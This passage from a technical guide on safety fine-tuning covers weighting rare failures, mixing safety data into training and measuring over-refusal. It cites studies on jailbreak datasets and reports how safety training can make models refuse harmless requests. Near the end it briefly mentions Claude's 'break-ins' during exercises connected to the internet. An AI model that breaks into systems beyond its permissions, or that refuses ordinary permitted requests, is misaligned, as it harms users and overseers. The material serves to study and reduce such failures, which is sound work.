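where $\tau$ is the share of events in the real population and $\bar y$ is their share in the training sample. If failures make up one case in 10,000 in reality and one in 11 after subsampling, the correction is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. Without it, the model would give a case with a true risk of 0.1% a risk of 50%.

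One can instead give the remaining benign cases more weight to make up for those removed. Wang found that correcting the intercept gives more precise estimates from the same data, but King and Zeng note that weighting works better when the model has the wrong form.

King and Zeng show that logistic regression also tends to underestimate the probability of rare events when the data contain only a handful of them. In a simple case where only the intercept is unknown, the estimated log-odds are too low by about $1/(2k)$, where $k$ is the number of events. With five events, the odds are estimated about 10% too low, while with 100 the error is only about 0.5%. The main reason is that a small sample of events seldom includes the ones that look most like non-events, so the fitted boundary lies too close to the obvious events.

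They also warn against collecting events and non-events from different places. If researchers compare liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans, the results will partly reflect who goes to hospital. Chatbot developers could easily make the same mistake by taking failures from professional testers and benign cases from ordinary users. A judge trained on those cases could learn to recognise the testers' writing style.

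Wang conjectures that these results hold beyond logistic regression. They are easiest to apply to a judge that outputs a single risk score, because the developer can subtract 6.9 from its log-odds. A chatbot has no single intercept to adjust, so if heavily weighted failures have made it too ready to refuse, the developer has to measure the over-refusal and retrain with a different data mix or failure weight.

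### Why large networks can outgrow their weights

Weighting some cases more than others matters most when a model can't fit them all. A small model has to get some training cases wrong, and the weights determine which ones. A large network may be able to get every training case right, and then it doesn't have to trade some off against others.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with a small image network that had to tell cats from dogs. They used 5,000 pictures of each and tried weights from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted versions gave the same label, compared with 78% of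 runs that differed only in their random starting point. (The 82% figure comes from majority votes over nine runs for each weight, which removes some randomness.)

Deleting images from one class changed the predictions, and weighting the smaller class back up did not undo the change. So weighting and subsampling can lead to different models after long training, even though they are equivalent in expectation at each step.

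The reason lies in the loss function. Define a case's *margin* $m$ as the amount by which the model's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the wrong one. For large margins, the usual loss, *cross-entropy*, is close to $e^{-m}$. Giving a case a weight of $w$ changes this to

$$w e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}.$$

A weight of 1,000 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 6.9 from the margin. That makes a big difference when margins are around 5. But once the network has every answer right, it can keep lowering the loss by making all the margins larger, so a fixed shift of 6.9 matters less and less.

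Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that if a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly, gradient descent approaches the same boundary for any fixed set of positive weights. That boundary keeps the closest cases as far away as possible. The weights affect only how quickly the model approaches it, and extra weight on the cases nearest the boundary speeds this up. If the classes overlap, the weights have a lasting effect. The paper also proves that for neural networks that can separate the data, the largest achievable margin doesn't depend on the weights when regularisation is very weak.

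This convergence can be extremely slow. The bound on the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, so halving the bound reached at 1,000 steps takes a million steps in total. A result about where training ends up may therefore matter little to a developer who stops much sooner.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that weights lose their effect because of the exponential tail of the loss. They used a loss whose tail falls off as a power of the margin $m$ instead, such as $1/m$. With $1/m$, a failure with a weight of 1,000 has the same weighted loss as a benign case only when its margin is 1,000 times as large. Increasing every margin by the same factor doesn't change this ratio, so the weights keep their effect.

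They tested the new loss on images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats, and on celebrity photographs in which only 33 of about 3,250 training images belonged to the rarest group. They trained every network until it fitted the training data perfectly. The new loss consistently beat weighted cross-entropy, by as much as 9% in test accuracy. Their theory also suggested using larger weights than the imbalance alone would imply. For a simplified linear problem with a 10:1 imbalance, a weight of about 1,000, the cube of the ratio, worked best. The same rule would give a weight of a trillion for an imbalance of 10,000:1, far beyond anything they tried. In the network experiments, they had to use smaller exponents to keep training stable.

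A simpler way to keep the weights effective is *early stopping*, which ends training before the margins have grown large. Another is *L2 regularisation*, which limits the growth of the margins by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't, presumably because it does not penalise large parameters. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, early stopping improved the results of both cross-entropy and the new loss. The new loss then did at least as well as cross-entropy, with a statistically significant advantage on the cats and dogs.

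Byrd and Lipton object that these remedies make a weight's effect depend on apparently unrelated settings, such as the strength of the L2 penalty. So a developer can't choose the weight based only on how bad a failure would be. They need to try several weights and compare the results on failures kept out of training.

### Letting training choose the weights

Another approach is to put more weight on whatever the model currently gets wrong. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, did this for systems that find objects in images, where easy patches of background vastly outnumber the objects. Their *focal loss* multiplies cross-entropy by an extra factor:

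$$-(1-p_t)^\gamma \ln p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the loss discounts easy cases.

Suppose a judge gives the correct answer a probability of 99% on each of 999,900 benign cases and 10% on each of 100 failures. Under cross-entropy, the failures account for about 2% of the total loss. Under the focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, they account for more than 99%. But the focal loss also emphasises mislabelled cases, because a confident judge has a high loss on them. If one benign case in 1,000 had the wrong label, there would be about ten mislabelled cases for every real failure.

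*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, divides the data into groups in advance and minimises the average loss of the worst one:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $n_g$ is the number of cases in group $g$. For safety training, the groups could be failure modes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an algorithm that keeps a weight for each group. It repeatedly increases the weights of groups with high losses, rescales them so that they add up to one, and uses them for the next training step. A group loses weight once the model does well on it.

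They tested this on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the model has to recognise hair colour, and few of the images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The text model was BERT, an older language model that researchers often fine-tune as a classifier. The table gives test accuracy on the group the model handled worst.

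| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, long training | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, long training | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

After long training, group DRO did little better than ordinary training on two of the three tasks. The models had already fitted almost every training example, so no group had a high loss left to reduce. Early stopping prevented this, and the choice of which group to prioritise then made a large difference. A strong L2 penalty worked nearly as well on the two image tasks, but it did not help BERT.

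Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with fixed weights that gave every group an equal share, tuning both methods. On the image datasets, fixed weights came close to group DRO, scoring 88.0% against its 91.4% on Waterbirds and 83.3% against its 88.9% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, fixed weights scored 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. The fixed weights seem to have overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

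Small groups are also easier to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues found that adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss helped, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. This gives small groups more weight in training. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, although average accuracy fell by about three percentage points. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) addresses overfitting by training most of the network on one part of the data and retraining its final classification layers on another. This method consistently compared well with group DRO on standard benchmarks.

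Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training an ordinary model briefly, collecting the examples it gets wrong, and training a second model on data that repeats those examples many times. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people often coincide with toxicity. On this data, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% with ordinary training to 69.3%, close to the 69.9% from group DRO, while average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.1%. However, balancing toxic and harmless comments worked about as well as group DRO here and is simpler, so it is worth trying first.

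On CivilComments, the repeated examples included 97% of the worst group. Only 8% of the repeated examples belonged to that group, but this was still far above its 0.9% share of the whole data set. The mix of groups seems to matter much more than the particular examples. When the researchers swapped each repeated Waterbirds example for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

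Just Train Twice still needs some group labels to choose its settings. Tuning it for average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The labelled set can be small, though. On Waterbirds, 119 examples worked as well as the full validation set, but half that number did not. A developer with few recorded failures therefore has good reason to keep some of them for choosing the settings.

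### What carries over to language models

All the text experiments above used BERT as a classifier. They are good evidence about training a judge, but applying their results to a chatbot that writes whole replies requires some inference. The rare groups were also much more common than catastrophes, at around 1% of the training data.

Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that the effect of the weights is unlikely to fade in an ordinary fine-tuning run. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. People usually fine-tune BERT on such data for three or four passes, but with the most extreme weights, the predictions took over 100 passes to settle. Developers often fine-tune today's language models for only one or a few passes, so the weights should still have plenty of influence. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning probably helps too, since it limits how far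 the model's probabilities can move, but none of these experiments tested it.

Oversampling could make the model overfit the failures badly even in one pass through the data. With 1,000 copies of each failure, the model trains on every failure 1,000 times and on each benign case once. It may memorize the 100 corrected replies early in the run. After that, their loss is close to zero and it learns almost nothing from the remaining copies. Writing varied versions of each failure may help, if they keep whatever caused it.

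Reply length can also undo the intended weighting. Many training programs average the loss over tokens, so longer replies count for more. Suppose the corrected reply to each failure is a 20-token refusal and the average benign reply is 400 tokens long. A weight of 1,000 would give the failures only about 0.5% of the total weight, compared with 9% if every reply counted equally. A developer should check how their software averages the loss before choosing a weight.

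In reinforcement learning, recorded failures are useful mainly as a source of prompts. The developer can sample those prompts more often, but this does little if the current model seldom repeats the harmful reply.

### What the record must contain

Weighting works only if the data contains correctly labeled examples of the failure modes that matter. It is easy to miss when this isn't the case, because results on the training data can still look excellent. In Sagawa and colleagues' long CelebA runs, group DRO scored 100% on the worst group in training and 41.1% on the same group in testing.

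Developers can detect memorisation by keeping some failures out of training from the start. If the model improves only on the failures it trained on, it has probably memorised them. Near-copies should stay on the same side of the split. If 40 failures come from one jailbreak template and the developer divides them at random, a model that has only learned to recognise the template will also do well on the held-out failures.

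If the held-out failures contain the same labeling errors as the training data, testing on them won't detect those errors, because a model that has learned to over-refuse will appear to have improved. A person therefore needs to check the held-out labels too.

Missing failure modes are harder to notice, because a held-out set drawn from the same record will lack them too. A developer can get some warning by leaving out one known failure mode at a time and testing whether training on the rest helps with it. Leaving out a group can do damage even when that group doesn't seem to be the main problem. When *Just Train Twice* removed waterbirds on water from the repeated examples, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, although ordinary training already got 96% of those birds right. If a failure mode has never occurred in the data, there are no examples of it to give more weight.

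## Choose how much of a language model's fine-tuning data is about safety

People who fine-tune chatbots usually control how much each kind of example counts by choosing how many to include. They rarely set a weight for each example. A *safety example* pairs a dangerous prompt with a safe reply, usually a refusal. If 1,000 of 20,000 training examples are safety examples and every reply counts equally, safety examples get 5% of the total weight.

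Developers can write dangerous prompts themselves instead of taking them from recorded failures. For example, they can write a request for nerve gas instructions, and a refusal to go with it, before any user has asked. They then have to decide how many of these examples to use, which prompts to favour and what harmless examples to mix in.

### A few hundred examples go a long way

Bianchi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that mixing a few hundred safety examples into ordinary instruction data could make a model much safer. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), their model replied safely to about 95% of toxic prompts when refusals made up about 5% of the data. Bianchi and colleagues also found that too many safety examples made the model refuse more harmless prompts.

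In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) retested the same safety data with several random draws. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary examples plus a varying number of safety examples, then measured the *attack success rate*, the share of attack prompts that get a harmful reply.

| Safety examples added | Share of the data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
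| 50 | 0.2% | 50.7% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% |

The benefit of adding safety examples flattens out after a few hundred. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a different model and data set. The model gave unsafe replies to 2.75% of 2,000 test prompts after training on 600 safety examples, 0.85% after 1,200 and 0.70% after 1,800. The difference between the last two results is only 17 failures versus 14, which is too small to show whether the rate was still slowly falling.

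These failure rates apply only to dangerous prompts, which are a small part of what users send. If one message in 10,000 were that dangerous, a 0.7% failure rate would still produce about 1,750 failures a day at ChatGPT's volume.

Adding more safety examples of one kind may also do little to improve safety on other kinds of prompt. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) increased the number of explicitly harmful prompts from zero to 100,000 in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. At first, the model became safer on both explicitly and implicitly harmful prompts, but then it kept improving on the explicit ones and hardly at all on the implicit ones.

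### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Later work has also shown that safety data can make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, such as maths and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They drew the safety examples at random from one of two public collections, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the tasks.

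| Model | No safety data | With BeaverTails | With Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 37.8% |

Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples in BeaverTails. In one, the prompt asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe reply complies. The original model had refused, so training on this example would make the model worse. Bad labels may not fully explain the result, though, because when they used only refusals of harmful prompts, balanced across types of harm, Llama's attack success rate fell to 27.9% but was still higher than with no safety data.

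Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning on maths problems. The models became less safe as the share of random BeaverTails examples grew. A small amount of Aegis data made them much safer, but adding more sometimes raised the attack success rate again. The researchers suggest that the models overfitted to the limited range of risks in the sample. This experiment covered only one task, so it is better evidence that adding safety data can make a model less safe than of the share at which this starts to happen.

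### Which dangerous prompts to favour

Training a model to refuse a prompt it already refuses changes very little. Zhang and colleagues tested this by dividing Aegis prompts into easy ones, which the model already refused, and hard ones, which it answered unsafely. They paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, so that only the prompts differed. In all three models, training on the hard prompts led to lower attack success rates than training on the easy ones.

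Their full method, DataRx, replaces this yes-or-no split with a score. It represents each prompt and reply by the model's internal activity, $h$, and calculates

$$R = \cos(h, C_r) - \cos(h, C_c),$$

averaged over the model's layers. Here $C_r$ is the average activity for 100 known refusals, $C_c$ is the average for 100 harmful replies, and the cosine measures how similar two patterns are. An example's score is $R$ for the reply in the data set minus $R$ for the model's own reply. It is high when the data set contains a clear refusal and the model would have complied, so it favours hard prompts and also screens out bad replies. With BeaverTails, choosing examples this way cut Llama's attack success rate to 13.7%.

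In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured the hardness of 5,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 64 replies to each prompt, and three automated judges voted on every reply. A prompt's hardness was the share of its replies that at least two judges considered harmful.

Gupta and colleagues used the model's own replies as the training targets. They dropped the 2,607 prompts on which the model never failed, because there was nothing to correct, and the five on which it always failed, because there was no harmless reply to train on. They then trained one version of the model on the harder half of the remaining 2,388 prompts and another on a random half.

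This measure of hardness works only for fairly common failures. A prompt that leads to a harmful reply once in a million tries has a 99.99% chance of producing none in 64 tries, and the method would then discard it. The measure also ignores severity, so a prompt that often produces insults ranks above one that occasionally produces a recipe for nerve gas. The five prompts on which the model always failed may have needed correction most, and Gupta and colleagues suggest having a stronger model write safe replies for them.

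Covering many kinds of harm helps too. With 150 safety examples, Pham and colleagues lowered the attack success rate from 27.4% to 20.4% by drawing equally from each category of harm and using only refusals. Li and colleagues instead looked for features inside a model that are more active on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, and chose prompts to cover as many of these features as possible. Their first version favoured long prompts, which have more features, and the resulting model did worse on short, simple harmful questions. They fixed this by dividing the number of new features each prompt added by the prompt's length.

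### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

A model trained on jailbreaks and refusals can learn to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained two more versions of their model. For every jailbreak prompt in the training data, they added a harmless prompt phrased like an attack, such as one with an elaborate role-play set-up, and paired it with a helpful reply.

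| Training data | Successful attacks | Refusals of harmless prompts phrased like attacks | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hard jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random jailbreaks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hard jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

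Adding harmless prompts to the training data let three more of every 100 hard jailbreaks succeed. It also prevented about 35 refusals per 100 harmless prompts phrased like attacks, and 18 per 100 plain ones. If plain harmless prompts outnumber attacks by 1,000 to one, leaving the harmless prompts out of training would cause about 5,900 extra refusals of plain prompts for each harmful reply it prevented. That is a lot of refusals to accept unless the harmful reply would be among the worst failures.

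Training on hard jailbreaks instead of random ones made the model safer but more likely to refuse. Gupta and colleagues think the easier jailbreaks in the random set may teach finer distinctions. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, showed the same pattern once the harmless prompts were included. But Gupta and colleagues trained each version only once, tested only two related models, and checked only each model's most likely reply. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that repeated sampling would find more failures.

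General harmless data is a poor substitute for harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models over-refuse because most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. A model trained to refuse help with a fake testimonial video may also refuse help with ordinary videos. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harmful intent. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help getting documents from the cabinet legally.

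They compared 248 of these rewritten prompts with about 22,000 general examples. A Llama 3 model trained on the general examples refused 96% of school maths problems, compared with 1% after training on the rewritten prompts. But the attack success rate on one set of harmful prompts was higher with the rewritten prompts, at 8.0% compared with 1.4%. The 96% refusal rate is far worse than anything in the other studies, so the rewritten prompts may reduce refusals less elsewhere.

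Training on harmless prompts that resemble the ones a model should refuse seems to reduce over-refusal only on similar prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained models to refuse certain political prompts. Adding matched harmless prompts reduced over-refusal near the boundary by 48 percentage points in one model and 53 in another, while correct refusals fell by only three and four points. Results on a general over-refusal test barely changed, so each failure mode probably needs its own matched harmless prompts.

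Li and colleagues generate lookalikes automatically. One model rewrites a harmless prompt to sound more dangerous until a safety classifier flags it, and a second model checks that the prompt is still harmless. In one case, the second model rejected a question about tracking an official's private schedule but accepted one about following the official's public appearances. A human reviewer found 91% of a sample of 200 prompts suitable.

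They combined 1,200 of these lookalike prompts with 1,200 safety examples. On average across several tests, a Llama model trained on the mixture gave unsafe replies to 4.4% of harmful prompts and refused 27.7% of harmless ones. These rates were 2.1% and 56.5% with 1,200 safety examples alone, and 27.4% and 18.1% with the lookalikes alone. Training on WildJailbreak's full 262,000 examples with the same settings gave 10.8% and 28.5%, both worse than the mixture.

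### How much ordinary data to keep

Adding only safety examples reduces the share of general data. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) expanded a small Brazilian Portuguese model's set of refusals to 1,539 but kept only 200 general examples, so the general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. Restoring the general share brought over-refusal down to 23.5%, and adding more examples of helpful replies, especially to people in a crisis, brought it down to 11.8%.

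Several things changed between those versions, so Menezes and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They kept the refusals and helpful examples fixed and varied the general share from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at a 10% share to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The model refused every harmful test prompt at general shares up to 30%, and between 87.5% and 93.8% of them at shares of 40% or more. They recommend a share of about 40%.

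That recommendation rests on very few cases. Each mixture was trained once and tested on 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts. The fall in over-refusal from 11 prompts to two is unlikely to be chance, but the later rise was only from two to four. The safety results from 40% upwards differ by a single prompt. The number of refusal examples stayed fixed while the number of general examples grew from about 200 to 2,700, so some of the effect could come from longer training.

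### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal is usually tested with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest, a common choice, has 250 of them, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The results depend heavily on the prompts. The Llama model that Li and colleagues trained on all of WildJailbreak refused 6.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts but 48.7% of those in FalseReject, a harder set. It is best to test ordinary requests separately from those that only sound dangerous, preferably using real requests from the people who will use the model.

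Measuring refusals also requires deciding what counts as one. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" is easy but misses refusals worded differently. In a larger test of the final Manacá model, the automatic check found no refusal in six of 218 replies to harmful prompts. Four of the six were actually refusals, and only one was a real safety failure. Some unhelpful replies don't count as refusals. When asked how to obliterate a city in a board game, the model trained on Li and colleagues' mixture gave some strategy tips, then warned against destroying real cities.

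A refusal rate can't substitute for a failure rate. A model can answer a dangerous-sounding prompt safely. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a small Llama model became less harmful over five passes through the data while complying with more requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models. One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

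### Choosing a mixture

These experiments used models with no more than nine billion parameters, so their best ratios are only starting points for a larger model. A developer can find a suitable mixture by experiment:

1. Sort the dangerous prompts into failure modes and keep at least two whole modes out of training, along with their harmless lookalikes. Use one to choose the mixture and save the other for a final test.
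2. Check the safe replies, then train several versions with different shares of safety examples, perhaps from 0.5% to 5%. Add a lookalike for each safety example and fill the rest with ordinary data. Repeat some runs with a different random seed to see how much the results vary by chance.
3. Plot each version's failure rate on the held-out mode against its over-refusal. Discard any version that does worse than another on both. The choice among the rest depends on how bad a failure is and how common each kind of prompt is in deployment.
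4. Stop adding safety data when it no longer helps on the held-out mode, even if the model is still improving on the modes it trained on. At that point, new kinds of prompt are more likely to help than more of the same.

A developer needs to test each version of the model on about 1,500 independent prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 5% to 3%. Somewhat fewer are enough if both versions answer the same prompts.

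All of this depends on someone being able to write or collect prompts that resemble the dangerous ones. That is easy enough for requests about nerve gas, but it would have been much harder for Claude's break-ins, because nobody knew the exercises were connected to the internet.

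## Train on the worst fraction of outcomes

Reinforcement learning usually raises the average score of a model's replies, but developers can instead use it to raise the average score of the worst ones. This requires a score for each reply, but no failures labelled in advance. Some safety methods already limit how harmful replies are on average, but *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) points out that very safe replies can then offset harmful ones.

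### Value at risk and CVaR

Call the total score of an outcome its *return*, written $Z$, with higher returns being better. The *value at risk* at *risk level* α is the lowest return that at least a fraction α of outcomes fail to exceed. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return within that worst fraction. Both measures come from finance, where α = 0.05 would mean the worst 5% of days. (Some authors count from the other end and call the same thing CVaR at 95%.)

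Suppose policy A produces ten equally likely returns: 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, −2 and −20. Policy B always returns 1.

| Policy | Mean | Value at risk, α = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | −2 | −11 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Policy A has the better average, so ordinary training would favour it. But policy A's two worst outcomes average −11, so training on CVaR at α = 0.2 would favour policy B. People who care about catastrophes use CVaR because it reflects how bad the worst outcomes are. If policy A's worst return were −2,000 instead of −20, its value at risk would still be −2, but its CVaR would fall to −1,001. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean.

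CVaR seems to require sorting the outcomes, which is awkward when the model changes at every step. The mathematicians Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a form that avoids this:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_\eta \left\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big] \right\}.$$

Here η is a threshold, and $(\eta - Z)_+$ is the amount by which an outcome falls short of it, or zero if it doesn't. For policy A at α = 0.2, the expression in braces takes these values:

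| Threshold η | Average shortfall | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.0 | −15 |
| −2 | 1.8 | −11 |
| 3 | 2.8 | −11 |
| 5 | 3.6 | −13 |

Raising η slightly increases the first term by the same amount. It also increases the shortfall of every outcome below the threshold, and the formula multiplies that increase by $1/\alpha$. The two effects balance when exactly a fraction α of outcomes lie below η, which here holds for any η between −2 and 3. A training program can therefore treat η as one more parameter and improve it by gradient steps alongside the model.

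### No case gains more than a factor of 1/α

CVaR is also the average that results from the most pessimistic reweighting of the cases, within a limit:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_w E[wZ] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le w \le \frac{1}{\alpha},\; E[w] = 1.$$

At α = 0.2, the largest allowed weight is 5. The most pessimistic weighting for policy A puts 5 on each of the two worst returns and zero on the other eight, which gives $(5 \times -20 + 5 \times -2)/10 = -11$. Group distributionally robust optimisation also trains against the worst weighting, but it assigns weights to predefined groups and does not cap them in this way.

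The cap severely limits how much CVaR can increase the weight of rare failures. If one case in 100,000 is a failure, CVaR at α = 0.1 raises its share of the total weight from 0.001% to 0.01%. Failures would get half the weight only at α = 0.00002. But a developer who has recorded the failures can directly give each one a weight of 1,000 or 100,000.

Large weights also take more data to use reliably. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) applies these objectives to language models and proves an upper bound on the error of a policy learned from a fixed set of preference data. Under this bound, the amount of data that guarantees a given error grows with the square of the largest weight, so halving α quadruples it.

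### Exponential tilting

The *entropic* objective, also called exponentially tilted, avoids a sharp cut-off between the tail and everything else:

$$-\frac{1}{\gamma} \ln E\big[e^{-\gamma Z}\big].$$

This is nearly the mean when γ is close to zero, and it approaches the worst possible return as γ grows. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to combine a model's average scores on several criteria, so that a good score on one can't fully make up for a terrible score on another.

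In training, each outcome effectively gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma Z}$. For policy A, the worst of the ten returns soon dominates.

| γ | Entropic value of policy A | Share of the weight on the return of −20 |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.4 | 10% |
| 0.1 | −3.2 | 54% |
| 0.3 | −12.4 | 99% |
| 1 | −17.7 | almost 100% |

Policy B's value is 1 at every γ. Unlike CVaR, the entropic objective gives every outcome some weight and sets no fixed cap on that weight. If benign cases return 0 and one case in 100,000 is a failure, failures get half the total weight once γ times the loss per failure reaches $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$.

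The drawback is that the weights depend heavily on the exact scores. At γ = 1, if a reward model mistakenly scores a harmless reply 10 points too low, the reply's weight is multiplied by about 22,000. Estimates from small samples are also too optimistic on average, because a sample that misses the worst outcomes looks much better than it should. Horwitz and colleagues show that this bias shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of samples, and give a way to track and subtract most of it during training. The threshold form of CVaR doesn't have this bias.

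### From the objective to a training step

To train on CVaR, the program samples a batch of $B$ replies, finds the return $\hat q$ that marks off the worst fraction α, and moves the model's parameters along

$$\frac{1}{\alpha B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i\, \mathbf{1}[R_i \le \hat q]\,(R_i - \hat q)\,\nabla \log p(y_i|x_i).$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of reply $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[R_i \le \hat q]$ is 1 for replies in the tail and 0 otherwise. The importance weight $w_i$ is 1 unless the developer sampled from a different distribution. Apart from selecting only tail replies, the formula is the simple reinforcement learning rule with $\hat q$ as the baseline.

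If the batch consists of policy A's ten returns and α is 0.2, then $\hat q$ is −2. The reply that returned −20 gets a coefficient of $(-20 + 2)/(0.2 \times 10) = -9$, so it becomes less probable. The other nine replies get coefficients of zero.

The estimator wastes most of the samples. At α = 0.05, a batch of 128 replies has only about six in the tail, so the update is about as noisy as one from a very small batch. Generating replies is often the slowest part of reinforcement learning, so wasting most of them makes training slow.

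It can also fail to reinforce successful strategies. Suppose a model answers angry customers with sarcasm 95% of the time, with returns between −6 and −2, and apologises the other 5% of the time, with a return of 4. The worst fifth of almost any batch contains only sarcasm. Training then makes the nastiest sarcasm less likely but never directly reinforces an apology. The model could settle on mild sarcasm and eventually stop producing the apologies it should have learned from.

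*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems with an algorithm called CeSoR. It starts by training on nearly all the episodes, so the policy can learn what success looks like, and then gradually lowers α towards its target. To waste fewer samples, CeSoR also uses the cross-entropy method, which learns to sample harsher conditions, such as more icy roads in a driving simulator. Importance weights then correct for the changed sampling. If the natural worst 5% of episodes came to make up half of each batch of 128, about 64 episodes would contribute to each update instead of six.

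A developer can easily copy the gradual schedule for a language model, but harsher sampling is more difficult because it requires a way to produce prompts or replies that are more likely to end badly.

### Very rare failures seldom reach the tail

If one reply in 100,000 is a failure, about one in 780 batches of 128 replies contains a failure. CVaR at α = 0.1 trains on the worst 13 replies in every batch. In the other 779 batches, those are the worst ordinary replies, such as rude or confused ones.

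When a failure does appear, it shares the update with 12 other replies instead of 127, which is the tenfold gain that the cap allows. Choosing a much smaller α doesn't help, because the tail of a 128-reply batch can't be smaller than one reply, or 0.8% of the batch. To expect even one reply from the worst 1 in 100,000, the developer would have to generate 100,000 replies for every update.

Even with unlimited samples, CVaR at α = 0.1 would give little reason to remove the failures. Suppose a failure returns −1,000 and the worst tenth of ordinary replies average −2, so CVaR is about −2.1. Eliminating every failure would raise CVaR by 0.1. Making that worst tenth of ordinary replies 5% less bad would raise it by the same amount and is probably much easier.

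Training on the worst ordinary replies may still help if they are near misses that share a cause with the catastrophe, but rude or confused replies often won't be.

CVaR is much better suited to prompts on which failures are fairly common. If 5% of the replies to a set of jailbreak prompts are harmful, a batch of 128 replies contains about six harmful ones. At α = 0.05, harmful replies would make up nearly all of the tail.

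### Risk-averse RLHF
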